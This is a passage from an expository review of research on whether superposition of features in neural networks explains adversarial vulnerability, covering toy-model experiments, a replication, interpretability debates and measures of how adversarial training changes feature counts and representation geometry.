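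Suppose only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1. It reads 1, its two neighbours read 0.31, and the other two features read −0.81. The network can remove the false readings by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying a ReLU. Feature 1 then reads 0.69 and the others read zero, so the network needs only two neurons here instead of five.

The clean-up fails when certain features occur together. If both neighbours of feature 1 are present and feature 1 is absent, feature 1 gets a reading of 0.31 and all the others get zero, so the network detects a feature that isn't there and misses the two that are. The overlap causes few such errors on ordinary data because the features are sparse. If each feature is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 2% of inputs contain two or more.

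Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can learn such arrangements. They trained networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and reconstruct it. When every feature was always active, the networks kept as many features as they had dimensions and ignored the rest. As features were active less often, the networks stored more of them, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions and then in more complicated shapes.

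According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), a ReLU readout can recover two features from one dimension almost perfectly if both are rare enough, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

### What an attacker gains from overlap

A larger layer might hold 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, pointing in random directions. Any two features overlap by about 0.1, and the overlap is as likely to be negative as positive. If a natural input has ten active features, each with a value of 1, their contributions to the reading of any other feature partly cancel and leave interference of about 0.3.

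An attacker can change every feature in whichever direction raises the target reading, so that nothing cancels. Changes of 0.01 then raise the reading by about 0.8, compared with 0.01 if every feature had its own dimension. This is the sum $\varepsilon m n$ again, with overlaps between features in place of weights. If the limit is instead on the Euclidean norm of the whole change, overlap multiplies the effect by only about 3.3, roughly the square root of the number of features per dimension.

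The gap in interference between natural inputs and attacks grows with the number of active features. With $k$ features active in $m$ dimensions, interference is typically about $\sqrt{k/m}$, but it can reach about $k/\sqrt{m}$ if all the contributions have the same sign. The width needed to keep interference small therefore grows in proportion to $k$ in the typical case but $k^2$ in the worst case. Shi and colleagues report a similar theoretical result, that a single linear readout needs a width nearly quadratic in $k$ to recover every combination of $k$ active features.

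In these calculations, the attacker changes features directly. A real attacker changes pixels, so the actual advantage also depends on how easily pixel changes can alter each feature.

Superposition is the opposite of redundancy, because it uses fewer dimensions than there are features, while redundancy uses more capacity than the information requires. If superposition causes vulnerability, advocates of redundancy are right that efficiency is the problem, but the remedy is more dimensions, not necessarily more cues. Adding cues to a layer of fixed width could increase the interference between features, so a designer who follows the majority-vote argument could make the problem worse.

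Overlap between cues for different classes is more useful to an attacker than overlap between cues for the same class. Two cues for the same class can share a direction without pushing the answer towards another class, although they then behave like copies of each other.

### Evidence from toy networks

Elhage and colleagues were the first to test whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attack. Without superposition, the reconstructed value of a feature depends only on that feature. With superposition, it also depends slightly on many other features, which gives an attacker more ways to change it. They attacked their toy networks with input changes up to a tenth as long as the average input. Attacks were hard to find by gradient descent on the sparsest data, where the ReLUs were nearly always at zero, so they calculated the best attack for each feature directly. Vulnerability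 more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

In a brief experiment, training against these attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks with a norm 80% of the input's. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to apply the result to real networks. The number of features may also have confounded the experiment, since a network that stores more features gives an attacker more to manipulate, whether or not the features overlap.

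Stevinson and colleagues (ICML 2026) built a classification task in which they could calculate the right answer for any input. Each input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, most of them zero. Each class has its own group of positions in the list, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest total. A linear network compresses the list into $m$ dimensions, then computes a score for each of the $k$ classes, where $m$ is smaller than $k$.

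After each attack, the researchers recalculated the totals and counted the attack as successful only if the true class stayed the same. This avoids the objection to Tsipras and colleagues' data model that an attacked input arguably belonged to its new class.

The best attack follows from a short calculation. Let $W_e$ be the matrix that compresses the input, and let $w_s$ and $w_t$ be the directions along which the network reads the true class and the attacker's target class. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the gap between the two scores by $(w_t - w_s)^\top W_e\,\delta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the most effective perturbation of a given length satisfies

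$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s).$$

The trained networks write the evidence for each class $i$ along roughly the same direction, $w_i$, from which they read its score. An attack that moves the prediction from class $s$ to class $t$ therefore changes the inputs of any class $i$ in proportion to $w_i^\top(w_t - w_s)$, so it also alters the evidence for classes other than $s$ and $t$.

Suppose each arrow in the pentagon now stands for a class, and an input has one unit of evidence for class 1 and none for the others. An attacker wants the answer "class 2". The smallest change that works lowers the evidence for class 1 to 0.78, raises the evidence for class 2 to 0.22, and raises the evidence for class 3 the most, to 0.35. This change has a length of 0.47 and leaves class 1 with by far the most evidence. If each class had its own dimension, the attacker would need a change of length 0.71,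 which would make the evidence for classes 1 and 2 equal, so a change of answer would no longer be a mistake.

Projected gradient descent found attacks close to those the formula predicted. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. This agreement is limited evidence because projected gradient descent follows the gradient, and for a linear network the formula gives the gradient of the gap between two scores. As Shi and colleagues note, the formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability. Two attacks that don't compute gradients matched the formula's predictions less closely, with similarities of 0.79 and 0.55 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

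The experiments on transfer are more informative. If the directions in one network are a rotated copy of those in another, all the overlaps are the same, and so are the best attacks. Stevinson and colleagues varied how similar the networks became by changing which inputs tended to be active together:

- With independent inputs, networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another.
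- When the classes occurred in pairs, 33% transferred.
- When each class tended to occur with its neighbours in a fixed circular order, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the transfer of adversarial examples between networks to brittle cues that the networks learn from the same data. In the toy task, adversarial examples transfer because the data lead different networks to represent features with the same pattern of overlap. Both explanations could apply to real networks at once.

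The most direct tests vary the crowding. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, the class directions settled at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Another test kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs.

### An independent replication

Independent researchers repeated the toy experiments in 2026 and reproduced the three main findings: attacks follow the predicted direction, robustness falls as crowding increases, and attacks transfer between networks with similar geometry. The table shows robust accuracy, in per cent, under input changes of Euclidean length 0.2.

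| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

Neither the number of classes nor the width explains the decline on its own. In the original results, ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2% robust accuracy, while eight classes in two dimensions gave only 11.1%. Four classes in two dimensions also did better than twenty in five. The original figures for uncrowded networks are below 100% even though no attack succeeded at full width, presumably because mistakes on clean inputs and changes that alter the true class also lower robust accuracy.

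Stevinson and colleagues also concluded that extra width improves robustness at the same level of crowding. In the replication, however, the wider network was less robust at two classes per dimension and about equally robust at three. The replicators trained their networks four times as long and used a stronger attack with random restarts, which the original paper describes but its released code lacks.

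The replication also weakens the evidence from cosine similarity. Its attacks matched the formula even at full width, where they failed to change the answer, so a close match doesn't indicate overlap. Comparing the attacks with random directions, which have a similarity of about zero, is also a weak test, because random directions that happened to fool the network had similarities of 0.21 to 0.64.

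Stevinson and colleagues expected features that often occur together to move apart to avoid interference. The replication found that they did so only when the layer had spare capacity. When capacity was limited, they collapsed onto a shared direction. A network with limited capacity might therefore merge cues that usually agree, turning them into copies and removing whatever protection they gave as separate cues. In the toy task, the merged features were evidence for different classes, so the result is only suggestive for cues that support the same class.

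### From toy networks to image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, image classifiers that process a picture as a set of patches. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores and varied its width. For each successful attack, they compared two lists of numbers:

1. The first list, which they calculated from the final weights alone, gives the overlap of each class direction with the direction from the true class to the target.
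2. The second list gives how strongly the change in the pixels pushes each class's score.

The comparison leaves out the true class and the target class, which would agree by design. In one case, an attack that turned a truck into a car also suppressed "horse" and raised "ship", as expected from the overlaps. The table gives the average correlation between the two lists for CIFAR-10 and the networks' accuracy. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 2/255.

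| Width of the narrow layer | Correlation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

For CIFAR-100, the correlation fell from 0.61 at 20 dimensions to 0.34 at 100, and ResNet-50 networks showed the same trend. Interference in the last layer thus helps predict the pattern of an attack on a real classifier. However, a narrow layer makes some of this agreement unavoidable. With two dimensions, all ten scores depend on a point's position on a plane, so moving the point across a boundary largely determines how every score changes.

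The correlation also doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, and accuracy under attack barely changed with the layer's width. Accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures rose from 50.2% to 77.2%, along with clean accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to attack isn't just a result of low capacity.

But the same figures suggest that crowding in the last layer isn't the main cause of vulnerability in these networks. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, yet accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points. Among the pictures the networks classified correctly without an attack, the share they still classified correctly under attack fell from about 20% to 15%. In the toy task, by contrast, giving each class its own dimension removed nearly all the vulnerability. Most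 of the vulnerability in the image classifiers must therefore come from something else, possibly from overlap among features in earlier layers, which these measurements don't cover.

Stevinson and colleagues ran the experiment most directly relevant to the claim that efficient training harms robustness. They trained vision transformers of width 384, with no narrow layer, on CIFAR-10 at increasing strengths of weight decay. They then counted the principal directions needed to account for 95% of the variance in the representation. With the weakest weight decay, the count was 29 and the correlation between the two lists was 0.14. With the strongest, the count fell to 6 and the correlation rose to 0.79.

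This is good evidence that weight decay can crowd class directions together even in a wide layer. But the table of results shows how closely attacks follow the interference, not how often they succeed, and the two diverged in the networks with a narrow layer. The suggestion that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerabilities therefore goes beyond these figures. In a summary for general readers, Stevinson and colleagues say that networks are vulnerable to adversarial attack because they store information efficiently. The evidence for this is much stronger in their toy networks than in their image classifiers.

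The explanation of transfer may also have limits. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 learned similar patterns of overlap even with different random starts, apparently because they all confused the same classes. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a network pretrained on 14 million other pictures, accuracy was close to 100% and the class directions were almost evenly spaced, but their order varied between runs. If shared overlap in the last layer explains transfer, attacks should transfer less well between networks trained this way.

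### Objections to superposition as a general cause

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Other causes clearly exist. The single weighted sum that Goodfellow and colleagues analysed is vulnerable even though it has no second feature to interfere with, and Nakkiran's black-and-white classifier was fragile because it had fitted wrong labels.

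Shi and colleagues question how much the experiments at full width prove. Widening a layer until every class has its own dimension increases the network's capacity as well as reducing overlap. An ideal control would remove the overlap while keeping the width and the number of features fixed, but this is geometrically impossible when features outnumber dimensions. The results for different widths and numbers of classes are a reasonable substitute, since neither width nor the number of classes explains them alone. However, they come from one artificial task with very small networks.

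Another objection is that deep, narrow networks tend to be more robust than shallow, wide ones, as Huang and colleagues found in 2022. If narrow layers have more superposition, and superposition causes vulnerability, the deep, narrow networks should be less robust. Defenders of the superposition account reply that networks with the same features and total number of neurons should have about the same amount of superposition, however the neurons are arranged. Critics answer that a narrow layer has to pack more into each neuron than a wide one to carry the same information about the picture.

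The critics assume that both networks carry the same information in each layer, but a deep network can discard irrelevant detail gradually and may need to carry less information in any one layer. Depth also affects smoothness and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate superposition. The comparison is still evidence against using layer width as a measure of fragility.

### How common is superposition?

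The final hidden layer of many networks is crowded because it has fewer dimensions than the network has outputs. A ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 dimensions. The language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 possible next tokens, or pieces of text, from 4,096 dimensions. Larger models have more dimensions but probably also more features to store, so they may be no less crowded.

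The features inside a network are unknown, so researchers have usually inferred superposition from polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread this evidence. The best-known example came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons and be stored there for later use. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit, now believes that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

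Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with modern improvements to its architecture and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Many neurons that seemed to detect a mixture of unrelated things turned out to detect related ones. For example, a neuron that first detected "iy" later detected "diy" and then "do it yourself".

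If Cammarata is right, a shortage of space has a different effect from the one in the toy models. Smaller versions of the retrained InceptionV1 learned coarser concepts rather than combining unrelated things. For example, they had one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. A more economical network would then have fewer distinct cues, as in the original argument for redundancy, rather than more interference between them.

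Other work from 2026 supports a similar view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that individual neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to untangle superposition. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neurons may still respond to unrelated inputs on different occasions. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promoted the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

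*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations from the expert layers of another Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9%. It also reports that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. Within each family of dense models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The reply does not test Cammarata's 90% estimate, leaving that for later.

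Superposition is an overlap between the directions of features, so it could occur even if each neuron represented only one feature. Neurons can also be polysemantic without any such overlap, if a network stores its features at right angles but not along the axes of its neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, the shared channel through which a transformer's layers pass information, but not in the neurons that read from it and write to it. Each layer of Llama 3 8B has 14,336 such neurons writing into a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output directions couldn't all be at right angles even if each neuron represented only one feature. The narrow layer in Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks imitates this stream.

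The neuron measurements also cover only ordinary inputs. An attacker can activate features in combinations that natural data never produce and exploit many weak effects that add up. So even if removing a network's weakest activations does little harm on ordinary text, an attacker might still be able to exploit them when they are present. Attacking Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1, in which almost no last-layer neurons mix unrelated concepts, would be a more direct test. If it fails as easily as other image classifiers, such neurons in that layer cannot be the main cause of its vulnerability.

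## Whether adversarial training adds or removes features

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a network robust, so comparing networks trained with and without it should help show what robustness requires. The robust network should have more features if robustness needs many overlapping cues, but fewer features, or at least less overlap between them, if superposition makes networks vulnerable. Researchers have reported both outcomes, partly because they count features in different ways.

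### Toy networks that drop features

Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions, using toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues. Each network compresses 100 feature values into 20 dimensions and then reconstructs them. In the first experiment, they trained 30 networks on data that varied in how often each feature was present, from 10% to 100% of the time. This confirmed Elhage and colleagues' finding that vulnerability rises with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 when the attacks targeted one feature at a time.

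Vulnerability to ordinary gradient attacks dipped at one point, where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip. A likely reason is that each feature then overlaps with only one other, so an attacker can't combine many small interferences.

In their second experiment, Gorton and Lewis trained the networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs, using perturbations with a tenth of the average input's norm. At the same sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In one pair they examined closely, the adversarially trained network had about half as much interference between features. The adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than their level of superposition predicted, so something besides the amount of superposition must affect robustness.

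Their measure is the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of dimensions. It equals the number of features per dimension if every stored feature has a direction of length 1. But a feature stored at half strength counts as a quarter, so adversarial training could lower the measure by weakening many features without removing any.

Elimadi used the same kind of network but checked each feature separately, counting it as dropped if the vector representing it was shorter than 0.01. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones at four sparsity levels, where each feature was present in 10% to 22% of inputs. Elimadi chose this range because the effect appears consistently there. When each feature was present in 2% of inputs or fewer, both kinds of network kept all 100 features, so adversarial training doesn't always remove features, even in toy networks.

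Elimadi then designated 30 of the features as robust and 70 as non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels, while the ordinary network kept every feature at the two sparser levels.

The design of the data nearly guarantees this result. Elimadi multiplied the robust features by 6.0 and the non-robust ones by 0.2. The attack was a tenth as long as the average input, or about 0.9 to 1.4. A robust feature is at least 4.6 when present, so the attack can't hide it. A non-robust feature never exceeds 0.2, and an attack of about half the allowed length could cancel all of those in a typical input. The 70 non-robust features also supply only about 0.26% of the total squared signal, so a network that ignores them loses very little. The experiment does show that the attacks cause the network to drop the non-robust features, since the ordinary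 network could keep them. But it doesn't show that the features of real pictures divide neatly into strong and weak.

Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more with the others, but the printed formula doesn't measure interference between features. The weight matrix $W$ has 20 rows, one for each hidden dimension, and 100 columns, one for each feature. The overlaps between features are the entries of the 100-by-100 matrix $W^\top W$, but the paper defines interference with $WW^\top$, a 20-by-20 matrix that compares hidden dimensions. This may be a misprint, but the analysis also normalises $W$ first. If that means scaling each feature's direction to length 1, the interference figures for dropped features describe directions that the network barely uses. The count of dropped features doesn't depend on the formula or the normalisation.

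These toy networks also can't be used to test the argument for redundancy. Their features are independent and each network has to reproduce all of them, so no feature can replace another that an attacker has corrupted. The experiments are evidence about the harm from crowding features together, but they don't show whether having several features that support the same answer would help.

### Cleaning features without removing them

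*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020), an earlier theoretical paper, argues that adversarial training mostly removes a small, vulnerable part of each feature and leaves the rest in place, rather than adding or removing whole features.

They prove this for a two-layer ReLU network and inputs built from $d$ possible features, of which about $k$ are present at a time. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the features. After ordinary training, a typical neuron's weights are roughly

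$$w_i \approx \Theta(1)\,M_j + \sum_{j' \ne j} \Theta\!\left(\frac{k}{d}\right) w^*_{j'}\, M_{j'},$$

where $M_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $w^*_{j'}$ is the weight of feature $j'$ in the rule for the label, and $\Theta$ hides constant factors. The first term detects one feature. The sum, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture, adds a trace of every other feature.

Suppose there are 10,000 features and an input contains 25 of them, each with a value of 0.2 or −0.2, so that the input has length 1. If the label weights are all 1 or −1 and the hidden constants are 1, each trace has a weight of 0.0025. On a clean input, the traces of the features present partly cancel and typically contribute about 0.0025 to the neuron's input. An attacker can change all 10,000 features by 0.001 each, choosing the signs so that nothing cancels. This change has a length of only 0.1, but it moves the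 neuron's input by 0.025, ten times as much. It also moves the other neurons towards the wrong label, so the effects add up in the final score.

The mixture builds up because its direction correlates slightly with the label on average, and gradient descent reinforces any such correlation. Clean inputs barely activate the mixture, so ordinary training does not remove it. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the network's robust accuracy stays near zero after ordinary training, even with unlimited data. They also prove that adversarial training then makes robust accuracy nearly perfect against attacks of the same size while changing the weights only slightly.

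Their model has as many dimensions as features, and all the features are at right angles to each other. Superposition therefore doesn't cause the mixture, and features can interfere even in a network with enough room for all of them. The process resembles the feature averaging that Li and colleagues studied.

Allen-Zhu and Li found the same pattern in real classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. An ordinary ResNet-34 had over 80% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. After adversarial training, these were over 65% and over 42%, yet most neurons' weights remained close to their earlier values. They started adversarial training from the ordinary network so that they could match neurons between the two. Starting there probably made small changes more likely than training from scratch. Still, the result suggests that a network can become much more robust with little change in its number of features.

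### Estimating features in image classifiers

Researchers can estimate a real classifier's features with sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations on each input as a sum of a few learned directions.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 classifiers that had been trained against attacks of Euclidean length 0, 1, 3 or 5. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because an autoencoder should do worse when a layer packs in more features. They say they have no other hypothesis for the lower error.

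Adversarial training may make neurons repeat one another more. Nanda and colleagues found more diffuse redundancy in an adversarially trained ResNet50 than in an ordinary one. In the adversarially trained network, a random tenth of the last-layer neurons scored above 0.9 for similarity to the whole layer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary network needed a larger share of its neurons to reach that score. When many neurons repeat one another, a layer's activity varies mainly along a few directions, so it is easier to reconstruct with a few active features, whether or not the features overlap. The ResNet18 result could therefore mean less superposition, more repetition, or both.

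Gorton and Lewis also found that attacks activate more features. At the network's last stage, the autoencoder used an average of 126 features for a clean image and 351 for one altered by projected gradient descent. This fits the idea that attackers combine many small effects, although an autoencoder may also need more features to describe any unfamiliar input.

### Effective features

Bereska and colleagues, in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, turned the output of a sparse autoencoder into a count. They add up how strongly each feature responds over many inputs and divide by the total for all features, which gives feature $i$ a share $p_i$. The number of effective features is

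$$F = \exp(H(p)), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

If four features each have a share of 0.25, then $F = 4$. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 and $F$ is only about 2.56, because one feature has most of the total share. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons $N$ gives the measure of superposition, $F/N$. In a layer of two neurons, the first case gives 2 and the second 1.28.

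Bereska and colleagues describe $F$ as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. This is hard to take literally, because four independent features need four dimensions to avoid interference, however unequal their shares are. A layer can therefore be in superposition even when $F/N$ is below 1. The measure does work well for comparisons. Across 100 toy networks, it had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated directly from the weights. The absolute numbers depend on the autoencoder's settings, and Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing only networks measured in the same way.

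Like the entropy measure in *One Bit Matters*, $F$ doesn't count copies, because an autoencoder can use a single direction to represent cues that always rise and fall together. A higher $F$ therefore suggests more variety, but it doesn't measure how often the network repeats each feature.

### When networks gain features and when they lose them

With this measure, Bereska and colleagues tested three hypotheses about adversarial training:

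1. It reduces the number of effective features in every network.
2. Harder tasks shift its effect towards reduction.
3. Larger networks shift its effect towards expansion.

They trained small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, and ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. They varied the number of classes, network width and attack strength, then measured each layer on clean and attacked inputs.

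The results contradicted the first hypothesis and supported the other two. On two-class tasks, adversarial training as much as doubled the number of effective features. On ten-class tasks, it removed up to 60% of them, especially in early layers. With three classes, mild attacks raised the number and stronger ones lowered it. The number fell more on Fashion-MNIST, the harder dataset, than on MNIST.

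Wider networks, by contrast, tended to gain features from adversarial training. Among networks with a single hidden layer, those with eight units or filters lost features on every task, while the widest gained features even with ten classes. In the ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half of their effective features and late layers gained up to four times as many. When the network was a quarter as wide, the late layers no longer gained features and the early ones still lost them, though the loss was smaller.

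Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds features when the task is easy for a network of that size (the abundance regime) and removes them when the task is already hard for it (the scarcity regime). Gorton and Lewis's toy networks, which had to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions, seem closer to the scarcity regime.

The abundance regime fits Shah and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained networks combined several simple cues, while ordinary networks tended to rely on the simplest one.

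Some of the loss of features may be due to failed training. The attacks on the small networks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is severe for a network with eight hidden units. Adversarial training sometimes fails altogether at such strengths, as it did in one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, and a network that has learned little would have few features. This could also explain why the three-class networks gained features under mild attacks and lost them under strong ones. Bereska and colleagues don't report robust accuracy for these networks, so their results can't rule this out.

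The gains are also uncertain, because $F$ rises whenever a network uses its features more evenly. In the four-feature example, equalizing the shares raises $F$ from 2.56 to 4 without adding a feature. Bereska and colleagues suggest training a single autoencoder on both the ordinary and robust networks, which could show whether the robust network elaborated the ordinary network's features or replaced them.

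### Dropout and repeated encoding

Dropout shows more directly how much capacity redundancy takes up, because it pushes a network to spread each piece of information over several neurons. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, compare this with an error-correcting code. If each layer loses a fraction $D$ of its neurons, a code with no redundancy keeps a share $(1-D)^n$ of the information capacity after $n$ layers, while a redundant code can keep a share $1-D$. For ten layers and a dropout rate of 20%, these shares are 11% and 80%.

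In experiments on an image autoencoder, increasing dropout concentrated the variance of the activations in fewer directions, which the researchers interpret as a sign of redundancy.

Bereska and colleagues found that dropout cut the number of effective features by up to half, even though this redundancy might be expected to increase superposition by making each neuron help carry more features. They trained networks with one hidden layer to decide whether four selected bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The narrowest networks lost the most features. They suggest that repeated encoding leaves room for fewer features, so the network drops the least useful ones. Accuracy also fell, so some of the decline in features may come from networks that hadn't learned the task.

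*Toy* calculations of capacity show why room is limited. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) assigns each feature a share of a layer's capacity and finds that the shares can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. In the formula that Shi and colleagues give, the share of feature $i$ is

$$C_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j \langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's direction. For five features arranged as a pentagon on a plane, each share is 0.4, and together they use exactly the two dimensions available.

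Spreading a feature over several neurons doesn't by itself take up more than one dimension. Two neurons can represent two features at right angles, one as the sum of the neurons' values and the other as the difference. But if dropout silences one of the neurons, the remaining one can't distinguish between the features. A network that has to work despite such losses therefore needs more neurons for each feature. If its size is fixed, this leaves less room for different features and can reduce the variety of cues that the majority-vote argument depends on.

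This effect may be small in large classifiers. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet50 networks with dropout rates from 10% to 80% and found almost no change in how well random subsets of neurons could replace the whole last layer. That layer has 2,048 neurons and is already highly redundant without dropout. Versions with only eight neurons in the layer had almost no redundancy.

### Comparing the counts

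Three other studies add to the disagreement. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) reports that a measure of the dimension of a ResNet-18's features rose from 12 to 143 with adversarial training. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that a different measure, the effective dimensionality of the model, fell by an average of 24% or 29% in ResNet-18 networks, depending on the training method. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, a robust version of the language model GPT-2 Small used 26% fewer autoencoder features than an ordinary version that was equally good at the task. The part of the robust model that carried out the task was smaller than the ordinary model's only when each part had to reproduce at least 90% of its full model's behaviour. At 85% the two parts were the same size, and at 70% the ordinary model's was smaller.

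| Source | What it measures | Network | Effect of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton and Lewis | Squared weights per dimension | Toy networks | Decrease |
| Gorton and Lewis | Autoencoder's reconstruction error | ResNet18 | Decrease |
| Elimadi | Features with more than negligible weight | Toy networks | Decrease at medium sparsity |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Change in each neuron's weights | AlexNet, ResNet-34 | Small change |
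| Bereska and colleagues | Variety and evenness of features | Small networks, ResNet-18 | Increase or decrease |
| Nanda and colleagues | Repetition across neurons | ResNet50 | Increase |
| *The Easy Path to Robustness* | Dimensions of the last layer's features | ResNet-18 | Increase |
| *Complexity Matters* | Effective dimensionality of the model | ResNet-18 | Decrease |
| *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* | Autoencoder features active on one task | GPT-2 Small | Decrease |

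Many of these results are compatible, because a network can use fewer distinct features and repeat each one more often. That would lower an autoencoder's count and raise Nanda and colleagues' measure. The jump from 12 to 143 dimensions looks harder to reconcile with the others, but it may have more to do with ordinary training. Ordinary classifiers tend to pull all pictures of a class towards a single point in the last layer, so a ten-class dataset such as CIFAR-10 needs only about ten dimensions. Adversarial training may raise the number by preventing some of this collapse.

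The work of Bereska and colleagues bears most directly on the claim that robustness needs more cues, because their measure responds to variety and they applied it to real classification tasks. The growth in features in late layers matches what the claim predicts for networks with spare capacity, and it is good evidence against the view that robust networks always have fewer features. But nobody has shown that the added features protect these networks. To show this, researchers would have to remove those features and find that robust accuracy fell more than clean accuracy.

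Nanda and colleagues' result supports a different part of the argument, that robust networks look wasteful on clean data. An engineer could discard most of the last layer of an adversarially trained ResNet50 and lose little accuracy on several new tasks. This redundancy may be a by-product of having fewer distinct features in a layer of the same width. Neurons that carry the same feature will also tend to fail under the same attack.

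## The geometry of robust representations

A count of features doesn't show how evenly a layer divides its activity among them. The eigenspectrum of a population of neurons describes this division. To obtain it, researchers show the population many pictures and treat its response to each one as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. The first principal direction is the one along which these points vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. The eigenspectrum lists the variances along these directions, $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, from largest to smallest.

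Many spectra roughly follow a power law, $\lambda_n \propto n^{-\alpha}$, where a larger exponent $\alpha$ means a steeper decline and more repetition across neurons. The extremes are a flat spectrum ($\alpha = 0$), where the neurons are uncorrelated and each one adds something new, and a spectrum with only one variance above zero, where every neuron repeats the same signal.

The participation ratio converts a spectrum into a number of dimensions in use:

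$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_n \lambda_n\right)^2}{\sum_n \lambda_n^2}.$$

It resembles the count of effective features, but uses the variance along each direction instead of the activity of each feature. The table shows it for a population with 100 dimensions.

| Exponent $\alpha$ | Participation ratio | Variance in the ten largest directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat) | 100 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 67 | 27% |
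| 1 (variance falls as $1/n$) | 16 | 56% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 95% |

By this measure, a population with a $1/n$ spectrum uses about 16 of its 100 dimensions. The weak directions still carry information, though an engineer might call the other 84 dimensions wasted.

### Why a flat spectrum is sensitive

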